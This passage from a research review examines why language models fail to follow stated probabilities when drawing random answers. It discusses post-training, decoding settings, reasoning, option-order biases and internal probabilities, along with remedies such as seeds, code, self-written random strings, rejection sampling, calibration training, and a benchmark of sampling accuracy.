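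Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model as it was before this stage. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the best policy under such a penalty when people compare two answers:

new probability ∝ old probability × (share of people who prefer the answer)^(1/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the old model answers "yes" 70% of the time, 60% of people prefer "yes", and β is 0.1. The odds of "yes" become 2.33 × (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 135 to 1, so a mild preference raises the probability of "yes" from 70% to more than 99%. If people had no preference, the split would stay at 70/30 under the formula.

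Training with rewards can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral's model got worse too, and its developer describes training it only on example replies. Such examples typically pair each question with one answer, which could teach a model to put nearly all its probability there, but Jang and colleagues did not test this. The OLMo-2 stages build on one another, so we can't tell from them how much worse each would make a model on its own.

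Some evidence suggests that post-training can improve sampling. It reduced Llama 3.1 8B's error on the 70/30 target from 0.15 to 0.02. This may be luck, since the same model missed a fair coin by 0.41, giving one side about 91% of the time. The base models also sampled poorly, and all three missed both uneven five-answer targets by at least 0.30. In the coin-flip experiments by Gupta and colleagues, base models mostly ignored a stated percentage, and post-trained versions did somewhat better. Post-training may therefore make a model more responsive to the numbers in the prompt while also making its answers more concentrated.

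### Decoding settings

Xiangming Gu and colleagues started from the settings Qwen's developer recommends (temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20) and changed one at a time. They tried temperatures from 0 to 2, top-p thresholds from 0.1 to 1, and top-k limits from 10 to no limit. No setting produced draws that passed a statistical test for matching the target distribution. The best result, for a normal distribution at temperature 1.8, had a p-value of 0.00000007, the probability that a perfect sampler would miss by at least that much. Temperatures up to 10 didn't help enough either, and at those settings the models often failed to give a readable answer.

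With many draws, even a small mismatch gives a tiny p-value, so a setting can reduce the mismatch and still fail the test. The tests show that no setting fixed the problem, but the draws did get closer to the target at high temperatures.

The recommended sampling settings could hardly have caused the failure when the target distribution was uniform. Equal probabilities stay equal at any temperature above 0, and a top-p threshold of 0.95 keeps all ten digits because any nine of them add up to only 90%. A model that gave each digit a probability of 10% and answered immediately would have passed.

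Jang and colleagues measured how much the decoder would have to adjust GPT-4o's raw scores to produce a 70/30 split. The likelier answer's score should be 0.85 higher than the other's, but it was 14.75 higher. Correcting this would take a temperature of about 17. At 2, the highest value OpenAI allows, the model would still give the likelier answer more than 99.9% of the time. So, at least for this model, the problem is in the probabilities that reach the decoder.

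### Written reasoning

A model that reasons before it answers can end up choosing the more likely option every time. Suppose it should answer "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.3. It might compare the two numbers, conclude that "yes" is more probable, and choose it. Each step sounds sensible, but reasoning that starts with this comparison will rarely end in "no", which should be the answer 30% of the time.

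Reasoning can also make up the random event. Xiangming Gu and colleagues print a summary of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning in which the model assigns each digit a one-in-ten chance, states that it has no random number generator, and picks 7 as random enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro's summary describes an internal generator that returns 3, but the model then answered 8.

Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a correct procedure, which was to write a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if the number fell in A's part of the range and B otherwise. For the 70/30 target, the model's answer matched its number in all 200 replies. But the numbers all lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so the answer was always A. Their standard deviation was 0.06, compared with 0.29 for uniformly random numbers between 0 and 1. GPT-4o applied the percentages correctly here and failed only to make the number random. On two of the targets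 with five possible answers, however, its answer matched its number in only 38% and 20% of replies.

Switching off reasoning doesn't solve the problem. When Xiangming Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for a number from 1 to 100 without reasoning, it answered 42 every time. Xiao and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning, asking models for explanations of 0 to 500 words before each draw. Longer explanations slightly improved the draws of Llama 3.1 70B, but they didn't consistently improve those of GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen 2.5 72B, and sometimes made them worse. Reasoning therefore seems to affect how a model fails more than whether it fails.

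### Wording, order and favourite answers

Llama 3.1 70B sampled more accurately when the prompt gave the chances of both answers instead of just one. Xiao and colleagues also tried two other wordings and three other models. The table shows the average total variation distance, which would be about 0.25 for a model that always gave the more likely answer.

| | Only "1" | Only "0" | Both, "1" first | Both, "0" first |
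|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Stating both chances made DeepSeek slightly worse, so no single wording is best for every model.

The order of the options also affects which ones models choose. When Xiangming Gu and colleagues listed five equally likely moves as left, right, up, down and fire, models favoured "up". When the list began with up and down, they favoured "left" and "right". In both cases, a favoured word was third in the list. This may be related to the same models' tendency to put a quiz's correct answer at C, but two lists are too few to establish a rule.

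Other preferences are for particular answers. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 all 200 times.

These favourites are distinctive enough to identify a model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) sent short requests such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100" to 165 models in four languages, with reasoning disabled. In the median test, the most common answer made up 71% of replies. He split each model's answers into two halves and checked whether their distributions matched. The error rate was 7.3% at the threshold where rejecting the same model and accepting a different one were equally common. In a follow-up, *Forty Questions* (2026), forty one-word answers to questions such as "Name a fruit" identified the correct model out of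 94 in 92.5% of cases.

The frequency of numbers in the training text can't fully explain which ones a model favours. Xiangming Gu and colleagues suggest that 7 and 42 are favourites because they are common in that text, but models trained on much the same internet have different favourites. Bruckner mentions other influences, including how a model divides text into tokens and how its developer post-trained it. Some favourites seem to be inherited, because a model's nearest match belonged to the same family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. But one heavily post-trained descendant of Llama 3.3 resembled Qwen models more than any Llama. Post-training might change a model's favourites by amplifying slight preferences in the base model. In the digit test, OLMo3's favourite digit, 3, had a probability of only 13% in the base model and 69% after post-training.

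A model's preference for one answer explains which answer it gives when the target is an even split, but not why it never gives the 30% answer when instructed to split 70/30. GPT-4o always answered A when Jang and colleagues gave A the 70% chance, and always answered B when they swapped the percentages, so the percentages overrode its preference for A.

### Misreading the instruction

A model might take a probabilistic instruction as a request for the more likely answer, much as Konold's students did with the rain forecast. That would explain the jump at 50% and GPT-4o's change of answer when Jang and colleagues swapped the percentages.

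The raw scores give this idea some support. GPT-4o's score for A already led by 6.5 before Jang and colleagues added the 70/30 instruction. If the model had tried to draw at 70/30 and fallen short, the instruction should have reduced this lead towards 0.85. Instead the lead grew to 14.75, as if the 70% were a reason to answer A. Another possibility is that GPT-4o understood the instruction correctly, but post-training had made it exaggerate every difference between options.

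50/50 targets are a better test of whether models fail because they believe they should give the likelier answer, since neither answer is likelier. GPT-4o still gave the same side of a fair coin in nearly every call, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in every call. When told to give 1 half the time, 5 half the time and never 2, 3 or 4, GPT-4o answered 1 in all 200 calls. A belief about likelier answers can't explain these results. A broader misreading could explain them, if the model took the instruction as a list of permitted answers, any of which would do.

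Clearer instructions should help a model that has misread the request. In one prompt, Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o what it had answered across 200 runs, explained that this was far from the target, and asked for the target distribution. Either misreading is unlikely with this prompt, yet the distance on the 70/30 target stayed at 0.30. In another prompt, they named the bias and told the model to counteract it. The distance fell to 0.125 on the 70/30 target but stayed at 0.50 on a fair coin. A misreading may contribute to GPT-4o's failure, but these results make it unlikely to be the main cause.

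Gemini 3 Flash fits the hypothesis better, because it split its answers between two equally likely options but rarely did so when one was likelier. Its answers for a fair coin were off by only 0.055, which a perfect sampler's could easily be in 200 draws, but it gave the likelier answer to the 70/30 instruction about 99% of the time. However, it strongly favoured one number when it had to choose evenly among five, so its ability to spread its answers may not extend beyond two options.

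GPT-5.4, the newest model in the comparison, did not always give the likelier answer. It chose the 70% option in 77% of calls in one run and missed the target by 0.13 in another. When it was asked for a number from 1 to 100, its most common answer, 73, came up only 11% of the time. But on a three-way target of 50%, 30% and 20%, it gave the likeliest answer in 94.5% of calls. A post-trained model can therefore avoid the failure on one target and still fail on another.

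A more direct way to detect a misreading would be to show the model the exact prompt and ask what a hundred separate replies to it should look like. A model that took the instruction as a request for the more likely answer should predict a hundred yeses. A model that predicted about seventy but still always answered "yes" would have understood the request and failed to carry it out. The model must not write out the hundred replies, since that would turn the test into batch generation.

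### Inside the network

*D-Models and E-Models* (Jia Gu, Huawei Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines models' token probabilities as they write long lists of random numbers. One target distribution gave 2 a 70% chance and 1, 3 and 4 a 10% chance each. Another was nearly even over nine numbers. The researchers read the probabilities before each number and found two patterns.

In *D-models*, such as Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and DeepSeek V3, the most likely next number generally had an average probability above 90%, including when the target was nearly even. In *E-models*, such as Mistral Small, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o, the probabilities were closer to the target, though still too concentrated. Raising the temperature flattened the E-models' probabilities much more than the D-models'. The two groups differed less in their finished lists than in their probabilities. On the 70% target, the average total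 variation distance was about 0.23 for D-models and 0.16 for E-models, while D-models did slightly better on the nearly even target.

A D-model could produce good proportions by keeping a quota, making a number more probable when it has come up too rarely. Jia Gu and colleagues tested for this and found correlations below 0.1 between a number's shortfall and the next change in its probability. They concluded that D-models probably plan the whole list. But the test rules out only a simple quota. A model that repeated a fixed pattern could also get the proportions right without that correlation.

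Jang and colleagues found something like a fixed pattern in GPT-4o, whose lists of twenty came out in almost the same order in ten separate calls. This is odd for an E-model, whose spread-out probabilities should produce a different list each time. The distinction between E-models and other models may depend on the prompt as well as the model.

GPT-4o can give several numbers appreciable probabilities in the middle of a long list, but when it must give a single 70/30 answer, the more likely option leads by 14.75. The network can evidently produce intermediate probabilities, so the problem must have something to do with the request for a single answer.

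Jia Gu and colleagues then converted the internal state at each layer of the open models into token probabilities, as if the network had stopped there. In every model but Gemma 2, the probabilities were fairly even in the early layers and became sharply concentrated near the output. They then stayed concentrated in the D-models but moved back towards the target in the E-models. The even probabilities in the early layers don't show that the model represented an even distribution there, because the final step that turns states into probabilities may not work properly on early states. All these measurements also come from lists, where concentrated probabilities can be appropriate given the numbers already written.

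Researchers do not appear to have published a direct test of whether a network represents the 70% in its prompt as a quantity, and where that quantity gets lost. They could train a probe, a simple program that tries to read the percentage from the network's internal states. But as *Where's the Plan?* (2026) explains in a study of how models plan rhymes, a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Researchers can test whether the model uses it by replacing an internal state with one from another run and checking whether the output changes. If inserting states from a 30% prompt into a run with a 70% prompt changed the answer from "yes" to "no", the network would be using those states to choose. The states might still encode only which answer is more likely, rather than the percentage, so the test would also have to compare targets on the same side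 of 50%, such as 60% and 90%.

*Represented but misread* (2026) tests what post-training changes by joining the early layers of a model at one stage of training to the later layers of the same model at another. It used this method on a different task, judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text, with factual statements that both stages judged alike as a control. The same method could test a 70/30 instruction by joining the early layers of a post-trained model to the later layers of its base model. If the joined model came much closer to 70/30 than the post-trained model did, the early layers would have kept the proportion, and the post-trained model's later layers would be causing the failure. If it still always answered "yes", the early layers might have lost the proportion already, or might be passing it on in a form that the base model's later layers can't use.

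## What does it show when a model succeeds with a seed, a tool or extra training?

Researchers can also look for the cause of a failure without examining the network's internals, by supplying one thing the task needs and checking whether the model then succeeds. To follow a 70/30 instruction by explicit reasoning, a model needs the proportions, an unpredictable number, a rule that turns the number into an answer, and enough arithmetic to apply the rule. If it fails alone but succeeds when given the number, it probably already had the other three.

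This inference is less secure when the help could have worked in more than one way. A hint can correct a misreading of the request, and a detailed recipe can supply all the reasoning about probability. So the help may have revealed an understanding the model already had, taught it something new, or given it the solution.

### A random number in the prompt

A *seed* is a random number or string that a fixed rule turns into a choice. Xiangming Gu and colleagues put one in the prompt, telling the model that 0.639 (rounded here) was a random number between 0 and 1, and asked it to choose with equal probability among red, green, blue, yellow, purple, pink and black. Qwen3-32B divided the range into seven equal parts and found that the number fell in purple's part. It checked this by multiplying the unrounded number by 7, which gives 4.48, and taking the whole part, 4, which is purple when the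 colours are numbered from zero.

The prompt did not explain this method. The same model also found a suitable method for a normal distribution with a mean of −23 and a standard deviation of 1. Given the number 0.025, it worked out that 2.5% of the distribution lies more than 1.96 standard deviations below the mean, and answered −24.96.

Larger models convert random numbers better. Among the Qwen3 models, the two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, failed a statistical test even when choosing uniformly among ten digits. The 4-billion-weight model passed on the digits but not on a normal distribution, and the 8-, 14- and 32-billion-weight models passed on both. The four models that passed on the digits all had the same p-value, 0.23, as would be expected if they had all converted the same list of random numbers without a mistake.

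Their answers could agree because each conversion has one right answer. Once the prompt contains 0.639, only purple is correct. The seed turns a request for a random choice into a calculation, which post-trained models are good at. The network should now put nearly all its probability on one word, whereas without the seed it would have to give each of the seven colours a probability of one seventh.

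The decoder was already supplying a random number, so it is a little misleading to say that the models had lacked one. With a seed in the prompt, the model doesn't have to set its token probabilities to the target. Its success with the seed suggests that this was the step that had failed.

The conversions are good evidence that the larger models already understood something about probability, since one sentence containing a number can hardly teach a model to divide a range in proportion to the chances. But the method is in many textbooks, and the sentence also hints that the user wants a random draw, so a model that usually takes "70%" as a request for the likelier answer might stop reading it that way. Success with a seed therefore can't show whether the model, without one, had misread the request or had failed to carry it out.

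### Running code and working through it by hand

A model that can run programs can use one to draw random numbers. When Xiangming Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python code, the models called Python's random number function correctly but kept getting the same few results. A pseudo-random generator computes its numbers from a seed by a fixed rule, so the same seed always gives the same numbers. Each call ran in a fresh copy of the Python environment, which probably started from the same seed every time.

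The researchers then told the models to take the seed from the current time. Gemini 3 Pro did this reliably and its draws became accurate, while Gemini 2.5 models sometimes left this step out. Clock-based seeds can still cause problems when many calls run at almost the same moment.

The model's program was correct, but the fixed seed in its environment kept it from reproducing the probability. A tester who saw only the answers could have mistaken this for the usual collapse onto one answer. Success with code is also little evidence of understanding. A program that prints "yes" when a random number is below 0.7 takes one line, and the training text contains many similar lines. The model has to translate the request into code, but the random number generator does the sampling.

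In another experiment, the researchers gave models a generator's code and a different seed on each call. The models could not run the code, so they had to work out the result step by step in their reasoning. For a random digit, Qwen3-1.7B got the generator's exact output 21% of the time, Qwen3-4B 93%, Qwen3-8B 98% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94%. The models had more trouble with a generator for normal distributions, which needs two random numbers for each draw. By the second number, the generator's internal state was so large that the models made mistakes when multiplying it.

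When the models had to choose the seed too, the bias returned because they kept choosing the same seeds. This comparison locates the fault more precisely than the one with running code, since the models did the same kind of arithmetic in both cases and only the origin of the seed differed. It is weaker evidence about whether they understand chance, because someone could work through a generator's multiplications perfectly without knowing that the result would be used as a random number.

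### A random string that the model writes itself

*String Seed of Thought*, a prompting method by Misaki and Akiba, has the model provide its own seed. The prompt tells the model to write a random string and then to "manipulate it to sample from the target distribution", but lets the model choose the method.

One common method is to add up the characters' numerical codes and take a remainder. Suppose the target is 70% "yes" and the model writes the string k7U. In ASCII, a standard numbering of characters, k is 107, 7 is 55 and U is 85, for a sum of 247. Dividing by 10 leaves a remainder of 7. If remainders 0 to 6 mean "yes" and 7 to 9 mean "no", the answer is "no". With the string k7Q, the sum would have been 243 and the answer "yes".

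A longer string helps because biases in the individual characters partly cancel out in the sum. Suppose a model writes a character with an odd code 70% of the time, and the answer depends only on whether the sum of the codes is odd. With one character, the sum is odd 70% of the time. With two, it is odd only if exactly one of the two codes is odd, which happens 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. With three characters the figure is 53.2%, and with four it is 48.7%. Each further character multiplies the distance from 50% by 0.4, so with ten characters the sum is odd almost exactly 50% of the time.

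Misaki and Akiba prove a similar result for more than two options, provided that the characters are independent and most of them are not too biased. They prove another for characters that depend on earlier ones, as a model's do, provided that the model uses a more elaborate rule and no character becomes too predictable. A longer string doesn't help if the model writes the same string on every call.

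They tested five models on a coin with a 30% chance of heads, using ten sets of 100 independent calls. The table gives the average *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, another measure of the difference between two distributions, multiplied by 1,000. Identical distributions score 0.

| | Plain instruction | With a random string |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 111.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 117.3 | 9.6 |
| o4-mini (high) | 86.1 | 13.1 |
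| QwQ-32B | 109.5 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 69.6 | 1.5 |
| Python's generator | 1.9 | – |

GPT-4o scored 117.3, the same as a model that always says "tails", so it evidently said "tails" in all 1,000 calls. With a string, it typically missed the target by roughly 12 percentage points, of which chance alone would account for about five. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, which reason at length, were about as accurate as the generator.

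GPT-4o had also failed when Jang and colleagues gave it a procedure that began with making up a number between 0 and 1. It did much better when it made up a string instead. This may be because a model that writes 0.42 has in effect already chosen "yes", so a preference for one answer can influence the number. A preference can't easily influence a string such as k7U, because the model writes it before working out which answer it will give.

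The prompt told the model to use a string to choose its answer, but not how to calculate the answer from the string. In replies that Misaki and Akiba examined, the model mostly used sums and remainders when the target probabilities were equal. When they were unequal, it often used a more complicated calculation in which the order of the characters also matters. Whatever the calculation, the model had to give each answer the right share of the possible results, so it could apply the target proportions to a new problem. The same models had failed with the plain instruction, which suggests that the string revealed this ability, although the idea of using a string came from the researchers.

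Models with fewer than about 8 billion weights often could not carry out the method. Larger models can also fail, for example if they start most of their strings with the same digit and then use only that digit.

### When the string is not random enough

In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked six newer models for random 16-character strings and found strong biases in all of them. Of 95 possible characters, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 94 across 1,000 strings, Claude Opus 4.6 used 68 and Kimi-K2.5 only 29. In another test, Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began its strings with K7mP9xQ2.

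They also tried String Seed of Thought on five continuous distributions, which Misaki and Akiba had not designed it for. It usually helped, but sometimes made the draws worse. The researchers' main measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap, across all values, between the actual and expected share of draws up to that value. For one skewed distribution, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.56 with a plain instruction and a worse 0.91 with String Seed of Thought. A perfect sampler would score below 0.096 in 95% of experiments of this size.

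Guo and colleagues therefore had the model write two strings, shuffle each one and compare them position by position. The model writes 1 if the first string's character has the higher code and 0 otherwise. The results form a binary number, which the model scales to between 0 and 1. For the strings K7m and Q2x, K comes before Q, 7 comes after 2, and m comes before x, which gives 010. That is binary for 2, and three digits allow eight values, so the scaled number is 2/8, or 0.25, which means "yes" for a 70% target.

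If both strings have the same biases, the two characters are equally likely to have the higher code, apart from ties. Von Neumann's method for getting fair tosses from a biased coin relies on the same symmetry. With two strings, Claude's score on the skewed distribution fell to 0.13, and the two-string method had the lowest score in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and distribution. The researchers also asked Qwen3.5-9B to write quiz questions with the correct option placed evenly among A, B, C and D. It put the correct option at C 64% of the time with a plain instruction, 38% with one string and 25% with a version of the two-string method.

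The researchers checked the draws at each stage of the calculation. In 20 of the 25 combinations, most of the final error was already there after the model had compared the strings. When a program wrote the strings instead, the error fell further. Poor seeds therefore caused more of the remaining error than poor arithmetic did.

This success is weaker evidence of understanding than the success with one string, although the draws are better. The prompt specified how to compare the characters and turn the result into a number between 0 and 1. The model then only had to report that number for a uniform distribution, but for the others it still had to know the distribution's shape to convert the number correctly.

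### Accepting or rejecting someone else's draw

Xiao and colleagues adapted *rejection sampling*, a standard way of turning draws from one distribution into draws from another. A program tosses a fair coin to propose an answer, and the model decides whether to accept it. If the model rejects it, the program proposes another. Their prompt describes both distributions and the proposed answer, but does not state the acceptance rule:

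chance of accepting an answer = target probability / (M × proposal probability)

M is the highest ratio of target probability to proposal probability among the possible answers. If the target is 70% "yes" and 30% "no" and the proposals come from a fair coin, the ratios are 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so M is 1.4. The model should accept "yes" with probability 0.7/(1.4 × 0.5) = 1 and "no" with probability 0.3/(1.4 × 0.5), or about 43%. If 1,000 proposals split evenly, it should accept all 500 yeses and about 214 of the 500 noes, which leaves 714 answers, 70% of them "yes".

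This reduced Llama 3.1 70B's average total variation distance across four wordings and 101 targets from 0.20 to 0.06. GPT-4.1 nano, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B also improved, and the error fell by more than half in most cases.

Accepting "no" 43% of the time is itself a random choice with a stated probability, but the indirect question helps partly because the model has to make that choice for only one of the two answers. It should always accept the other one, and models do this well. An error in how often the model accepts "no" also leads to a smaller error in the final share of "yes". If the model accepts "no" 63% of the time, 20 points too often, the program collects 500 yeses for every 315 noes. The share of "yes" is then 61%, only 9 points too low.

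The method can't correct for a model that makes no random choices. If the model always rejects "no", every accepted answer is "yes". When the target is a fair coin, the model should accept every answer, so a model that always accepts would pass perfectly, even though all the randomness comes from the program's coin.

The prompt accounts for part of the improvement. When the researchers removed the random proposals and measured only how accurately Llama accepted a fixed answer, the average distance was 0.12, compared with 0.20 for direct draws. In this test, Llama often left M out of the formula in its reasoning. When told to include M, it calculated the acceptance probability correctly, but its decisions became less accurate and the distance rose to 0.18. The same instruction raised the distance for the full method from 0.06 to 0.07. The better draws therefore do not show that the model understood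 rejection sampling, since it drew better when it got the formula wrong.

One of Llama's replies is better evidence of understanding than the improvement in its draws, because it correctly describes a step that the model did not carry out. The target was 75% ones and the proposal was a 0. Llama calculated the right acceptance probability, one third, and wrote that it should compare this with a random number but had no way to generate one. It then rejected the 0 because a third is less than a half, and added that this was an incorrect use of the method. The prompt had stated that Llama had no random number generator, but had not explained how to use one.

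### Training a model to draw

All the methods so far leave the model's weights unchanged. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) instead trained 12 open models, with 0.6 to 27 billion weights, on prompts that named a distribution and asked for one random number from it. In one version, the model learned from the correct probabilities for each next token. In the other, it saw each prompt many times, each time with a new answer that a program had drawn from the target distribution.

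The second version is ordinary training on example replies, which may make models' answers too concentrated. Here the examples for a given prompt varied in the right proportions, and the models' draws improved about as much as in the first version. This fits the suspicion that answers become too concentrated when the training examples give only one answer per question, rather than from training on examples in general.

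The researchers trained the models on 24 families of distributions and tested them on 12 others. The typical error fell by a factor of two to four. Some of the new families were variants of old ones, such as a normal distribution with its ends cut off, but others were quite different, such as a distribution with four separate peaks at positions given in the prompt. The new families also included yes/no draws and choices among six outcomes, both with stated probabilities, and these tasks are close to a 70/30 instruction.

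A model that had only learned to vary its answers more would also improve on many of these tests. Raising the temperature varies the answers too, but no temperature gave the original models both valid numbers and as good a fit as either trained version. Even when Baldelli and colleagues chose the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results, only the smallest model did better without the extra training.

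Some of the improvement carried over to ordinary language. On requests such as naming a random city or animal, the first version of the training raised Qwen3-14B's share of distinct answers from 11% to 49%. Eight of the 12 models gave significantly more varied answers after either version, while the two Llama models and the smallest Qwen gave less varied ones. These requests had no stated target, so the results are evidence of greater variety but not of greater accuracy. Quiz questions do have a target, an even spread of correct options. Most models came closer to it, but Llama 3.2 3B's distance from it increased from 0.07 to 0.19.

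The models also became worse at GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, although some of the larger models improved on average across five general tests. The training used short answers without written reasoning, which may have made the models reason less when they needed to. The loss is some evidence against treating accurate draws as a sign of mathematical understanding, because the models got better at drawing while getting worse at arithmetic. But GSM8K is not a test of probability, and the researchers did not check whether the models could still explain or calculate chances as well as before.

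Training can supply an ability that wasn't there, so the trained models' success is weaker evidence about the original models than success with a seed. But their improvement on new families of distributions suggests that the originals already had some of the necessary knowledge. No training prompt asked for a Poisson distribution, for example, so a model that draws from one better after training probably learned its shape from its original training text, and the new training taught it to use that shape when setting its token probabilities. The first version of the training made only 189 updates to the weights, which also makes it unlikely that the models learned about all these distributions from scratch.

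### Is needing an outside source itself the failure?

Guo and colleagues object to treating tool use as success. They argue that a model that has to call a random number generator for even a basic draw has "merely memorized the vocabulary of probability". Like Zhao and colleagues, they compare sampling to arithmetic.

But their method also relies on a source of randomness outside the network. The two strings differ from call to call only because the decoder draws their characters at random, and at temperature 0 they would barely vary. Every method that makes a model's answers vary across identical prompts needs such a source, so needing one can't show that a model lacks understanding. Jang and colleagues accordingly describe the failure as "calibration, not randomness".

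People who understand probability also rely on outside sources of randomness. Someone asked to say "yes" 70% of the time might look at a watch and say it whenever the second hand is in the first 42 seconds of the minute. They need to understand 70% to choose that cutoff, so they have learned more than the vocabulary. A model that divides a seed by ten and answers "yes" for seven of the ten possible remainders has done much the same thing.

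The objection is stronger when the tool does nearly everything. If the prompt states the probability and the model copies it into a line of code, an accurate result is little evidence of what the model understands. The gene problem requires more, because the model must first work out that 40% of the doubtful reads should go to gene A. If it then calls a generator with that figure, the tool is used only to make the random draw.

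A model that can draw random samples without tools is also useful in practice. Xiao and colleagues point out that many systems don't let a model run code.

For some requests, a random number generator isn't enough. Baldelli and colleagues note that someone who asks for a random city has given neither a list of cities nor their probabilities. The model could write a list and use a random number to pick from it, but the list would probably leave out cities that the model seldom names.

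## Can a model reproduce a distribution without understanding it?

A hardware random number generator measures electrical noise in a chip and turns it into numbers. If these are scaled to between 0 and 1 and a circuit outputs "yes" whenever the number is below 0.7, the device will follow a 70/30 instruction almost perfectly over any number of calls. Like a weighted coin, the device understands nothing, although whoever set the threshold had to know what 70% means.

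A language model that did equally well would be harder to judge, because it would also have processed the request. It would have connected the 70% with the word "yes", and presumably produced a different distribution if the request had said 40%. Its success would show that it can turn a written request into a distribution, but it might do so with very little understanding.

With people, making something is usually harder than judging it, so good work is fair evidence of understanding. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that this doesn't hold for generative models, which may produce impressive work without understanding it as well as the work suggests. Its experiments with language and images supported the idea, though the results varied by task.

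### UnpredictaBench

*UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 models produce random outcomes on 448 tasks. In 159, the model has to give one value from a named distribution, such as a Poisson distribution with an average of 18. Another 79 describe a situation without naming the distribution. For example, an engineer inspects six components that fail with probabilities between 3% and 6%, and the model has to give a possible number of failures. In 160 tasks, the model reads a short Python program that uses random numbers, then gives a possible output. The rest are 20 requests to shuffle a short list and 30 computing scenarios, such as which of three servers answers first.

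The researchers sent each prompt in 100 independent calls at temperature 1, with reasoning switched off. They compared the answers with 10,000 correct draws, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two sets' cumulative shares. A statistical test turns this gap into a p-value, and the model passes the task unless the p-value is below 0.0001. The score for N answers per task is:

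KS@N = number of tasks with p ≥ 0.0001 / number of tasks

With 100 answers, a model passes if the gap is below about 0.22, which is lenient. On a 70/30 task, any share of "yes" between about 48% and 92% would pass. In the six-component example, there is a 76% chance that none fails, so a model that answered "0" in 95 of 100 calls would pass, and one that always answered "0" would only just fail.

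Python's random number generator passed every task. The best model, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Super 120B, passed 32.6% of them. Qwen3.5 2B, a small model with 2 billion weights, passed 17.7%, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 15.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 4.7%. The largest Qwen3.5 model, with about 200 times as many weights, passed 3.4%.

This score probably doesn't measure understanding of probability. The smallest Qwen3.5 model scores far better than the largest, but larger models have usually been better at calculating with probabilities or drawing inferences from them.

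### What the ranking measures

To pass a task, a model has to put its answers in the right range and spread them correctly. The scores for smaller numbers of answers help separate these requirements. With two answers, a model fails only if both lie in the same extreme tail, which contains less than 1% of the target distribution. With ten, a model that keeps repeating one value can still pass on a continuous distribution if that value lies in roughly the middle third. With twenty, it fails even if it repeats the exact median.

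| Percentage of tasks passed | 2 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 94.9 | 88.6 | 77.2 | 32.6 |
| GPT-4o | 97.1 | 89.0 | 74.2 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 87.0 | 79.7 | 58.6 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.4 | 88.1 | 63.0 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.4 | 39.8 | 23.8 | 8.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.8 | 76.7 | 33.8 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 94.9 | 54.6 | 16.8 | 3.4 |

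After two answers, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the two highest scores of the 20 models. Claude's score then fell from 77% to 34% between ten and twenty answers, where a model that keeps giving a value near the middle would start to fail. Its low final score seems to come mainly from answers that were too alike. Llama 3.2 1B failed nearly half the tasks after two answers, so it often didn't produce numbers of the right size.

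Getting the range right doesn't take much understanding either. A prompt about a Poisson distribution with an average of 18 already contains a good central value, and a model could copy that number without knowing the distribution's shape.

Other comparisons suggest that narrow output accounts for many of the failures. On the text and code tasks, Claude passed 9.6% when the target distribution was narrow and 0.5% when it was wide. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.2 increased Nemotron's average score on these tasks from 5% to 40%. Asking OLMo 3 7B for ten values per reply instead of one increased its score from 6% to 24%. Neither change gives the model information about the target. But variety alone is not enough for a high score. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most varied answers of seven models on a separate test of novelty, yet passed only 2.8% of the text and code tasks.

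Abaskohi and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of failure and attribute the weakest models' scores to "a fundamental lack of distributional understanding". They may be right about Llama 3.2 1B, but they did not ask any model to describe or recognise the distributions, so they had no separate measure of understanding.

Their closest substitute compares prompts that named or directly described the distribution with prompts that left the model to infer it. A model that fails because it can't identify the distribution should do better when the prompt names it. Nemotron did, passing 41% of the explicit tasks and 26% of the others. GPT-5.4 passed 14% of the explicit tasks and 20% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, and the two groups contain different tasks, but it isn't evidence that GPT-5.4's main problem was identifying distributions.

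Post-training lowered the scores of all three models that the researchers tested both before and after it. Llama 3.2 1B's pass rate on the text and code tasks fell from 11.3% to 2.8%, Qwen3.5 2B's from 16.6% to 13.3%, and Ministral 3B's from 17.8% to 16.6%. The paper's discussion calls these differences gains from post-training, which contradicts its results for the individual models. Post-training is very unlikely to have removed most of Llama's knowledge of probability, so a change in how the model answers better explains the fall.

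### High scores that need little understanding

Llama 3.2 1B did best on the computing scenarios, passing 59%, while Nemotron passed only 3%. In these scenarios, Llama failed to give a valid answer on the first attempt in 69% of calls, and the researchers had to ask again. Its score equals 13 out of 22, which suggests that it gave too few valid answers to be scored on the other eight tasks.

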